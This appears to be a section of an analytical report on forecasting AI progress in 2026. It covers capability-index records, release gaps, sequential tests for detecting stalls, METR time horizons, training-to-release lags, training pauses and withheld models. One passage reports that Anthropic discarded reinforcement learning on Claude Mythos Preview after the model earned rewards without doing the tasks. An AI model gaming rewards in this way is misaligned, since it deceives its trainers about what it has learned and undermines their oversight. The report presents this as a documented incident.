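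The lists behind these counts can also omit relevant models. Amar Ujala's list of 14 OpenAI models leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, both of which set ECI records, presumably because the newspaper treats them as versions of other models. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, with a score above GPT-5's.

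Watching one laboratory gives a much noisier signal than watching all of them. Google went 166 days in 2025 without beating its own best ECI score, from the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and 175 days in 2026, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Other companies set three records during each stretch.

Anthropic went even longer between overall records. It held the record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and, on the September scores, did not hold it again until Fable 5, 719 days later. In the meantime its own best score rose from 130.0 to 157.7, about as fast as the frontier. An observer who followed only Anthropic's overall records would have missed this improvement.

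The choice of index also mattered in September, when GPT-6 Astra set a clear ECI record but only tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on Artificial Analysis's (2026) index.

### More version numbers, about the same number of records

By Segreto's count, the average gap between flagship releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If the trend continued, there would be a new flagship every day by about 2029. Segreto warns against treating this as a measure of progress. Much of the fall comes from more laboratories releasing models, since eight companies that each release one every month or two will together release them frequently.

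The gaps at individual companies have also shrunk, though less sharply. Anthropic's average fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto attributes part of this to companies selling improvements in smaller pieces instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

His own test for real acceleration is that the gap between releases shrinks while the gain from each release stays the same. He would measure that gain by time horizon, but a rough check using the ECI suggests the releases don't meet the test. He counts 12 flagships in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 by mid-July 2026. Epoch AI's table has six records in 2024, seven in 2025 and four by mid-July 2026. Flagships became several times more frequent, while records kept roughly the same pace. The ECI frontier rose steadily at 14 points a year, so progress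 per flagship fell from about 0.6 points in 2025 to about 0.3 in 2026.

This effect also applies to the gaps between records. If a company splits a four-point improvement into two releases of two points each, it sets two records instead of one, and the average gap shrinks even though the rate of progress hasn't changed. Returning to fewer, larger releases would lengthen the average gap, and the resulting lull would not be evidence that capabilities were improving more slowly.

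### November 2026 and the frontier now

The busiest weeks of 2026 show how little a launch count reveals. Of the 44 models in Amar Ujala's count, 12 came out between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three or four days, compared with one about every nine days earlier in the year. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that took its dates from the developers' own pages, lists eight launches between 9 and 18 November alone:

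- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic)
- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon (Google)
- 12 November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google)
- 16 November: Qwen4-Max (Alibaba)
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI)
- 18 November: Gemini 4 Neon (Google)

At most two of the eight releases set an ECI record. Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Hydrogen replaces Google's line of fast, cheap models. Neon, released eight days after Carbon, brought what Artificial Analysis (2026) called a small gain in intelligence over it, at about 17% less cost per task. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, each charged a fifth less for their new flagship than for the one it replaced. These changes help customers, but most don't bring transformative AI closer in the way a higher top score might. The release dates are also partly a matter of choice, since Google had already given Carbon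 to a group of cyber defenders in late October.

The cluster also affects how to read the months that follow it. Globaia puts the ECI frontier at 174. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The frontier is therefore at the top of the expected range, although some of the difference could come from refitting. If Globaia's figure is right, the trend line will not catch up to the current frontier until about mid-April 2027.

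If progress continues at its usual rate, the next gap is likely to be longer than average, though the next record could easily come sooner because individual models land above and below the line. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with o1, which landed 1.6 points above the line in December 2024 and then led for 104 days, the longest gap since GPT-4's. If a forecaster counts the days without a new record from 17 November 2026 and compares the total with a 51-day average, the result will reflect the size of the last jump as well as the speed of progress.

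## When new models appear but capability stops rising

When companies keep releasing models but none sets a record, counting only the days since the last record ignores most of the evidence, which is in the new models' scores. Missing the record by five points is stronger evidence of a stall than missing it by half a point. A forecaster can use the scores to test whether the trend has slowed, but a single low score is hard to interpret because it might come from a weak model, a poor measurement or the start of a stall.

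### Adding up the shortfalls

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for data that arrive one piece at a time, when the observer wants to decide as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two predictions. Suppose a capability index rises about 15 points a year and a new frontier model appears every 51 days. If progress continues at that rate, each model should gain about 2 points, so the kth should score about 2k points above the starting level. If progress stopped at the start, the kth should still score at the starting level, about 2k points below the trend line.

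Real scores scatter around either path. Assume that the scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After each release, the forecaster takes three steps:

1. Measure how far the new model falls below the trend line, and call this shortfall $d_k$.
2. Calculate $z_k = 2k(d_k - k)/\sigma^2$. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the score is under a stall than under the trend.
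3. Add $z_k$ to a running total. At +2.3, the logarithm of 10, the evidence favours a stall by a factor of 10 and the test signals one. At −2.3 it favours the trend by the same factor and the test ends. Anywhere in between, wait for the next model.

A model that lands halfway between the two paths adds nothing to the total. Later releases count for more than early ones, because the paths move further apart. If every new model is exactly flat, the factor in favour of a stall grows like this:

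| Flat releases | Days | Shortfall in points | Factor if σ is 2 | Factor if σ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 102 | 4 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 153 | 6 | 1,100 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 204 | 8 | over a million | 43 |

Two flat releases are enough when the scatter is 2 points, but when it is 4 points it takes four releases, or about 200 days. Even in a real stall with a scatter of 2 points, the total passes 2.3 by the second release only a little over half the time, because of chance variation. If the trend is intact, the chance of a false signal is at most one in ten, however long the test runs.

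The scatter in this example is assumed, but Epoch AI's error bars suggest a plausible range. Its intervals for GPT-4o (124.2 to 130.7) and Gemini 3 Pro are about equally wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2 points for each. GPT-5's interval is nearly twice as wide. The records since September 2024 lie closer to their own trend line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but that figure leaves out the models that disappointed, because a record can't score below the previous record. Using it would give two flat releases a factor of about a thousand, far more certainty than two models can justify.

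The choice of models matters as much as the scatter. Few new models set records even in normal times, so a test that included all of them would indicate a stall almost every year. Using only the best new model in each 51-day window makes the test fairer.

Measuring from the last record can also mislead. After a jump like the one in November 2026, three releases that only matched the new high until mid-April 2027 would look flat, though none would fall below the trend line.

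Progress can also slow without stopping. If the rate halves, the shortfall grows by only one point per release. A test designed for that case needs about 200 days when the scatter is 2 and about 300 days when it is 4.

Wald's test assumes that the forecaster knows when the stall would have started. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, from the 1950s, handles an unknown starting point. To detect a bend in a trend, the forecaster keeps a separate total for each release at which the stall might have begun and watches the largest. This catches a stall that starts late, but picking the largest of many totals produces more false alarms, so the threshold has to be higher than 2.3.

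A change in trend is easier to identify in retrospect. Epoch AI had about two years of data on each side when it dated the acceleration to April 2024. Someone in the middle of a lull has plenty of data from before the possible slowdown but only two or three models from after it.

### Error bars wider than the progress

METR's time horizon is harder to use for this purpose. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes most of the long tasks, only a few failures determine its horizon.

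*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Taken alone, that interval allows for a model slightly worse than GPT-5.2 or one about eleven times better. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, and a stall would have been equally hard to see.

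The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans about 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months. A stall lasting most of a year could fit inside either interval.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because many of the errors are shared. METR (2026) put its usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction and said they are a bit smaller for relative comparisons. It still saw little point in caring whether a model was just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it. At a four-month doubling time, 51 days of normal progress lengthens the horizon by only about a third, not much more than the differences METR would ignore.

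Testing more models doesn't average out errors that come from the tasks, because every model is tested on the same ones. Few of those tasks are long. METR (2026) doubled the number lasting eight hours or more when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, but they still make up only 31 of 228. If some of those 31 are unusually easy or hard for AI, the results for every frontier model will be skewed.

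### Ceilings and missing measurements

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because the best models have reached the top of its task set. Two models that complete nearly every task will get similar results even if one is much more capable.

Progress on any test scored in percentages appears to slow as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI models each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On such a curve, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 55% would raise a score of 95% by only about one point. Scores near the top would therefore rise at about a fifth of their earlier pace, even if capability were improving as fast as before.

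Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. The ECI avoids this problem by linking old benchmarks to newer, harder ones, but it still depends on a supply of hard ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR now needs tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days. It also points out that METR did not test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs that many engineers use to run them, and credits those programs with much of the practical improvement during 2025. Such progress could continue while METR's results appear to plateau.

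A forecaster can distinguish a benchmark's ceiling from a stall in capability by looking at tests where models still have plenty of room to improve. If new models score 97% on one benchmark and keep improving on another where the best score is 40%, they have reached the ceiling of the first. If successive models stay at 40% on the second, a ceiling can't explain the lack of progress there.

Sometimes a new model has no published result. In mid-August 2026, the latest entry in METR's update log was from 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no published time horizons, although the Pro version of GPT-5.5 had set an ECI record in April. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, that its capacity is limited and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. No newer model had extended METR's trend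 in the chart that the writer Ramez Naam discussed in late November.

Six months without a new point on that chart is not evidence of a plateau, because an unmeasured model adds zero to the running total in the sequential test. The expected shortfall keeps growing in the meantime, so one late result can recover much of the lost evidence. With a scatter of 4, a flat score on the fourth release alone favors a plateau by a factor of 7, compared with 43 if all four releases had flat scores.

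### When the workplace and the benchmarks disagree

Whether a new model counts as an advance can depend on the measure used. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes was the longest so far. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who cared mainly about reliability would therefore have seen no progress, even though many programmers found the model startling.

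The gap between benchmarks and real work is larger. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

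Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project could finish much faster, perhaps ten times faster by the estimate Naam cites. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than ordinary work and are scored automatically.

If workplace horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they would trail by five doublings, or about 20 months, and rise at the same speed. That constant delay could greatly affect when transformative AI arrives, but it wouldn't be a slowdown, so it has no bearing on lulls. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon rising far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

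OpenAI's published numbers partly support him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November edition, agents' success rate between March and October rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation turns these into horizons, by drawing a curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month and taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths:

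| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents can complete with 50% success has grown only a little more slowly than METR's four-month doubling, but the length at 80% success appears to have nearly stalled. Both estimates come from the same four numbers, and the 80% estimate is much less certain because it requires extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Whether that counts as a lull depends on how reliable AI must be to transform the economy.

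Workplace data have their own weaknesses. In its September edition, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and that its graphs left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also change what they delegate. Success rates can stay flat despite rising capability if researchers hand over harder work as models improve, or rise without any gain in capability if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks may have changed, as the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes. According to the same report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14, so OpenAI had no lull on that measure.

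Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* soon cited the main chart from Naam's essay against a critic who had argued that the exponential growth in METR's horizons and the ECI points to very short timelines. The best evidence for the critic's view comes from METR's eleven-week examination of internal data at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so METR could not measure the change in slope precisely even with a year of data and access to unreleased models.

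METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, which is close to Naam's complaint about benchmarks in general. Naam also objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public report. The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

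## The delay between training a model and releasing it

By the time a model sets a record on the ECI, its developer has usually had it for weeks or months. The release lag L is the time from the end of training to public release, so a quiet period today reflects what laboratories were finishing about L ago. A constant lag only shifts the dates, but a growing one can create a lull in releases while work inside the laboratories continues at full speed.

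### Four stages and their dates

Development starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code. A large run takes weeks or months, and the results can disappoint, as OpenAI's did for about two years. The developer then turns this base model into a useful assistant or agent through post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in artificial environments and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Testers then check the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the developer releases it, often to a few organisations first.

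Developers sometimes undo part of a model's post-training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Developers seldom publish the day on which training ended, but for some models there are dates that help to bracket it:

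| Model | Known point in development | Release or system card | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining recently finished, 24 March 2026 | Release, 23 April 2026 | A month or a little more |
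| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity test results, 7 August 2026 | First release, 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Knowledge cutoff, June 2026 | Release, 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

OpenAI spent most of GPT-4's seven months testing its safety and adjusting its behavior. The March date for GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, comes from *GPT5.5 released*, an online discussion in which a commenter compared the reported end of pretraining with the launch 30 days later. Some Nvidia employees had tested the model for several weeks by launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), so outside testing probably began before OpenAI had finished post-training.

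Anthropic's staff likewise had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published the model's *System Card* (2026). Astra's four-week delay began when OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability after recent tests. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the model's training can't have ended before June and its delay was at most about five months.

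None of these intervals is exactly L. GPT-5.5's includes post-training, GPT-4's includes at least part of it, and Astra's starts after testing began. They suggest that L is now between a few weeks and a few months and was longer in GPT-4's time. Two months is a reasonable working figure.

The release date can also be ambiguous. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI's list of releases dates GPT-6 "for everyone" to 7 October. The lag for GPT-6 therefore varies by up to 34 days, depending on which group's access counts as the release.

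### What a constant lag does

Suppose labs release every model exactly L days after finishing it. Two models finished G days apart are then released G days apart, so the public sees the same gaps that an insider would have seen. The Bayes factor for a silence of length t is therefore the same as it would be with no lag.

A lag of L days between finishing a model and releasing it shifts the period that the silence covers back by L days. If the last record appeared t days ago, its developer finished it t + L days ago. No developer finished another record-setting model between then and L days ago, because the public would have seen it by now. The silence gives no information about the most recent L days. With a lag of two months, four quiet months cover the time from six months ago to two months ago.

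If there was a stall, it began roughly t + L ago, where t is the length of the silence and L is the lag between training and release, so outsiders learn of it late. In the earlier example, with average gaps of 51 and 100 days, 114 days of silence shifted the odds by a factor of 3. If a stall begins just after a laboratory finishes training a record-setting model, a lag of 60 days means that the same shift comes 174 days after the stall begins. With a lag as long as GPT-4's, it would take almost eleven months.

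The public also learns of a recovery late. If laboratories finish a better model today, the public won't see it for another L days, so a reader may be most worried about a stall after it has ended.

Because of the lag between training and release, the laboratories also have better models than the public does. If the best models improve by 14 ECI points a year, a two-month lag puts the best finished model a little over two points above the best public one. Someone forecasting when transformative AI will first exist should expect it to exist before the public can use it, by about the length of that lag.

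Real lags vary from model to model, and the record gaps limit how much. A public gap includes the lag of the model that ends it but not the lag of the model that starts it. If lags are independent of each other and of the gaps between completions, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{public gap}) = \text{Var}(\text{internal gap}) + 2\,\text{Var}(L)$$

The public gaps have a standard deviation of about 26 days. Even if laboratories finished record-setting models on a perfectly regular schedule, the standard deviation of L could be no more than 26/√2, or about 18 days.

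A late release also lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it. If differences in release delay caused most of the scatter in the gaps, long gaps would tend to be next to short ones, and the correlation between neighbouring gaps would be close to −0.5. In the 17 gaps from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6 Astra, it is +0.16. This suggests most of the scatter comes from the timing of the work itself, although 17 gaps is a small sample. The data also omit any model that waited so long that a rival overtook it, because it never set a record.

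### How a growing lag imitates a slowdown

Now let the lag grow by g days for each day that passes between completion dates. A model finished on day c appears on day c + L₀ + gc, where L₀ is the lag at the start. Two models finished G days apart then appear further apart than that:

$$\text{public gap} = (1+g)\,G, \qquad \text{visible rate} = \frac{\text{internal rate}}{1+g}$$

Suppose the lag rises from two months to five over six months of completions. The lag grows by half a month per month, so g is 0.5 and a 51-day gap between releases stretches to about 76 days. The first of these models is released in month two and the last in month eleven, so six months of completed models come out over nine months. Once the lag settles at five months, releases are again 51 days apart, but each comes three months later than it would have with a two-month lag.

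A forecaster who didn't know about the lag would misread those nine months. They contain about 3.6 records on average, where the earlier pace would have produced 5.4, even though the laboratories made the same progress in both cases. With average gaps of 51 days for short timelines and 100 days for long ones, the formula that counts the whole record gives a B of 0.37 for 5.4 records, which favours short timelines by nearly three to one. For 3.6 records it gives 1.2, which slightly favours long timelines.

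A shrinking lag has the opposite effect and can look like acceleration. Based on the dates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's lag fell from about seven months to about one over the 43 months between the two models' completion. That makes g about −0.14, so the visible frontier would have moved about 16% faster than the internal one. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90%, so shorter lags could explain only a small part of it. The lag may have shrunk mostly within a few months around April 2024, which would have had a larger effect, but only until the lag stopped shrinking, and the faster pace has lasted more than two years.

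Competition makes it hard for one developer's lag to slow the public frontier. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a model that waits five months is nearly six points behind the newest finished models when it comes out. A single cautious developer would lose the record to its rivals, and the industry's gaps would lengthen much less than its own. For the industry's gaps to grow by half, most leading developers would have to lengthen their lags together, perhaps because they faced the same new rule or safety problem.

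An outsider can check whether the delay between training and release has grown by comparing each new model's knowledge cutoff with its release date. If that interval lengthens along with the gaps between record-setting models, a longer delay probably explains part of the lull. The check is rough, because developers can add recent data late in training.

### Pauses in release and pauses in training

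If a developer delays the release of a finished model by x days but keeps training its successors, the gap between releases grows by x days before that model and shrinks by x days after it, so the total length of the two gaps doesn't change. If the developer pauses training for x days, every later model is finished x days late unless something speeds up the work. The public sees a release pause immediately but sees the effect of a training pause only after the lag between training and release.

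Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training work in 2026:

| Developer | Dates | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a month from April | All changes to its production RL environments |
| OpenAI | Two weeks after an incident in July | RL training on its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models |
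| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models |

These pauses were only partial. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing while the largest run was on hold. That run restarted ten days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), although the company still held back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic had resumed most RL by the end of August, and its April freeze applied only to changes in the training environments.

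OpenAI's September pause in training its best models lasted 11 days, according to company figures quoted by the news agency ANI. OpenAI still released new models during the pause. Its list has GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Someone counting launches would have seen an unusually busy fortnight, even though that training had stopped.

Anthropic likewise released Fable 5.1 while some of its RL environments were still on hold. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* speculates that the model had finished training a while earlier and that Anthropic had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release, which would fit a lag of a month or more.

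GPT-6 Astra's delay involved pauses in both release and training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US government it planned to delay the release. The two-week pause also included some of Astra's training. The later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a release.

News of the pauses also came late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. Anthropic described its April freeze in a post at the end of August. A forecaster who relies on announcements can think a pause is continuing after it has ended, or not know about one while it is happening.

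### Two weeks against the usual scatter

OpenAI's two training pauses of known length lasted 14 and 11 days, both short compared with the 26-day standard deviation of the record gaps. A 14-day pause would lengthen an average gap from 51 to 65 days, but under the gamma distribution of shape 4, about a quarter of ordinary gaps are longer than that. Both pauses in the same gap would lengthen it to 76 days, which about 15% of ordinary gaps exceed. A pause lengthens only one gap, so collecting more gaps doesn't make its effect easier to detect.

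The gap that contained the summer pauses, from Fable 5 on 9 June to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lasted 86 days. About one ordinary gap in ten is longer. If the two-week pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the gap would have been 72 days without it, and nearly one ordinary gap in five is longer than that. The pause may well have lengthened the gap, but an 86-day gap could also have occurred by chance.

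A forecaster who knows about a pause should still subtract it from the length of the silence. If every developer stops for p days and the resulting delay falls within a silence of t days, a new record could have appeared on only t − p of those days. With the same gaps of 51 and 100 days, subtracting 25 days from a 120-day silence lowers B from 3.2 to 2.5. But only OpenAI took those two pauses, and it set 14 of the 19 records from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore fairer to subtract 14/19 of the 25 days, or about 18 days, which gives a B of about 2.7.

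### Whether later work made up the lost time

In August OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By mid-November the public frontier had not obviously fallen behind. Globaia's figure of 174 is about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, whereas 25 days of normal progress adds about one point.

The high score is weak evidence that OpenAI made up the lost time. Nobody knows how high the frontier would have been without the pauses, and a one-point loss would be smaller than the error in a single model's score. The release dates are also weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 47 days after training restarted and 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's previous two records were 133 days apart. But OpenAI may have done much of the work on GPT-6.2 before the September pause. Anthropic took the record with Fable 5 in June despite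 its month-long freeze in April, but the model might have come sooner without the freeze.

How much time a developer can recover depends on what the pause cost. If it cost only computing, a growing stock of chips makes up the loss cheaply. Suppose a developer's computing capacity triples every year. The work that today's chips would have done in two weeks then takes 14/3, or just under five, days on the chips available a year from now, and about half a day on those available in three years. With capacity growing at a continuous rate r, a pause of x days that the developer makes up T years later costs

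$$x\,e^{-rT} \text{ days}$$

If the pause instead interrupts a chain of experiments that each depend on the previous result, extra chips can't reduce the two-week delay. Real research includes both kinds of work. Time spent on repairs can also help later. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its production environments and reinstated those environments only once they were fixed, which may have made later training more productive.

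Some of the measures introduced with the pauses keep using resources after training restarts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer that had to monitor everything this way would have five-sixths as much left for the work itself. If capacity triples every year, it takes about two months to grow by 20%, so the developer would stay about two months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is longer than OpenAI's two dated pauses combined. The real delay should be smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's computing.

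Research can slow without an announced pause if a lab moves staff to other work. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

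## Strong models the public does not see

Developers may never release some models, rather than just releasing them late. In November 2026 METR disclosed that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products was missing them. When developers withhold models, the visible rate of progress is the actual rate multiplied by the share of progress that developers show, so a quiet period could mean that either has fallen.

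### The visibility share

The visibility share, v, is the fraction of record-setting models that developers release. Suppose laboratories produce such models at the rates *a* and *b* of the earlier formula, and release each with probability v. The public then sees records at a rate of v times *a* or v times *b*. Since v may differ between the two hypotheses, the Bayes factor for a silence of t days is

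$$B(t) = e^{(v_s a - v_l b)\,t}$$

where $v_s$ is the visibility share under short timelines and $v_l$ the share under long ones.

A constant v needs no correction, because the 51-day average gap comes from public records and already includes the usual amount of withholding. If laboratories normally release three out of four record-setting models, they produce one every 38 days and the public sees one every 51. A forecaster has to adjust only if v has fallen since the period those records cover, or would be lower under one hypothesis than under another. In the calculations below, v is relative to its usual level, so a v of 1 means the usual amount of withholding.

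If v falls to one half under both hypotheses, both visible rates halve, and a quiet period must last twice as long to reach any given factor.

Withholding a single model can cause a long lull because it merges two ordinary gaps into one. Under the gamma distribution with shape 4, this raises the chance of a gap over 120 days from 1.6% to 28%. If developers withheld an extra one in ten record-setting models while progress continued as normal, about 70% of the gaps over 120 days would contain a withheld model.

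### When silence favours short timelines

A laboratory that is close to automating its own research has a reason to keep its best model, since the model may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. That would make v lower under short timelines. With average gaps of 51 and 100 days, and with v at its usual level under long timelines, a 120-day silence has these effects on a reader who starts at even odds:

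| v under short timelines | Average public gap under short timelines | B | Probability of long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 days | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 64 days | 2.0 | 66% |
| 0.51 | 100 days | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 170 days | 0.6 | 38% |

A quiet period is not evidence for either hypothesis when $v_s a = v_l b$, because the public then sees records equally often under both. If $v_s a < v_l b$, a quiet period is a reason to shorten timelines.

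Anyone who relies on the reversal to treat a lull as a sign of secret progress must also lengthen their timelines whenever a company releases a record-setting model. If v is 0.3 under short timelines, each new public record multiplies the odds on long timelines by 1.7, because laboratories on the verge of transformative AI would rarely have made such a record public.

Few forecasters can be sure that laboratories would go quiet, or when. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, under short timelines, transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and expects v to drop to 0.3 in the last year before it arrives. The chance that this last year has already begun is one in five. A 120-day silence then has a B of 1.7 instead of 3.2. If laboratories had the same one-in-five chance of going quiet under long timelines, for other reasons, B would be 2.2.

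If laboratories would go quiet only under short timelines, further silence soon stops strengthening the case for long timelines. B peaks at about 1.8 after 160 days and then declines, because bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation relative to deliberate secrecy. Taken literally, the formula puts B below 1 after a little more than a year, but by then a laboratory that went quiet a year before transformative AI should have produced it. If none has appeared, that is evidence against the hypothesis that short timelines led to the silence.

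Competition limits the reversal, just as it limits the effect of one developer's longer lag. OpenAI set 14 of the 19 records up to GPT-6 Astra. If it stopped releasing models, v wouldn't fall as far as 5/19, because some rival models that would have come second would set records instead.

### What developers withheld in 2026

A model can be out of public view because it is unfinished, held for safety, or kept for internal use. An unfinished model is part of the ordinary release lag. A model held for safety, or an improved successor, usually comes out once the developer has better safeguards. A model kept for internal use can stay hidden for as long as it is worth more to the developer inside than on sale, and the reversal depends on this case. Safety holds could become more common as transformative AI gets closer, because stronger models can do more damage, but the two clearest holds of 2026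 became public knowledge within weeks.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February. It published the model's system card on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class available to everyone, came out on 9 June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began and 63 days after the system card. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the company's earlier trend.

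Whether those 63 days count as a quiet period depends on which sources a forecaster follows. One who read system cards knew about Mythos in April, while one who counted only public models saw nothing of it until June. System cards are free to read, and reading them raises v.

The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's next flagship by two and a half to seven weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, that is at most two points of normal progress.

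OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is harder to classify. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presented 722 manuscripts that the model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that OpenAI had a strong unreleased system, but they don't show how far it was ahead of public models in months or index points. They also don't show whether the model was unfinished, too expensive to sell or more useful inside OpenAI.

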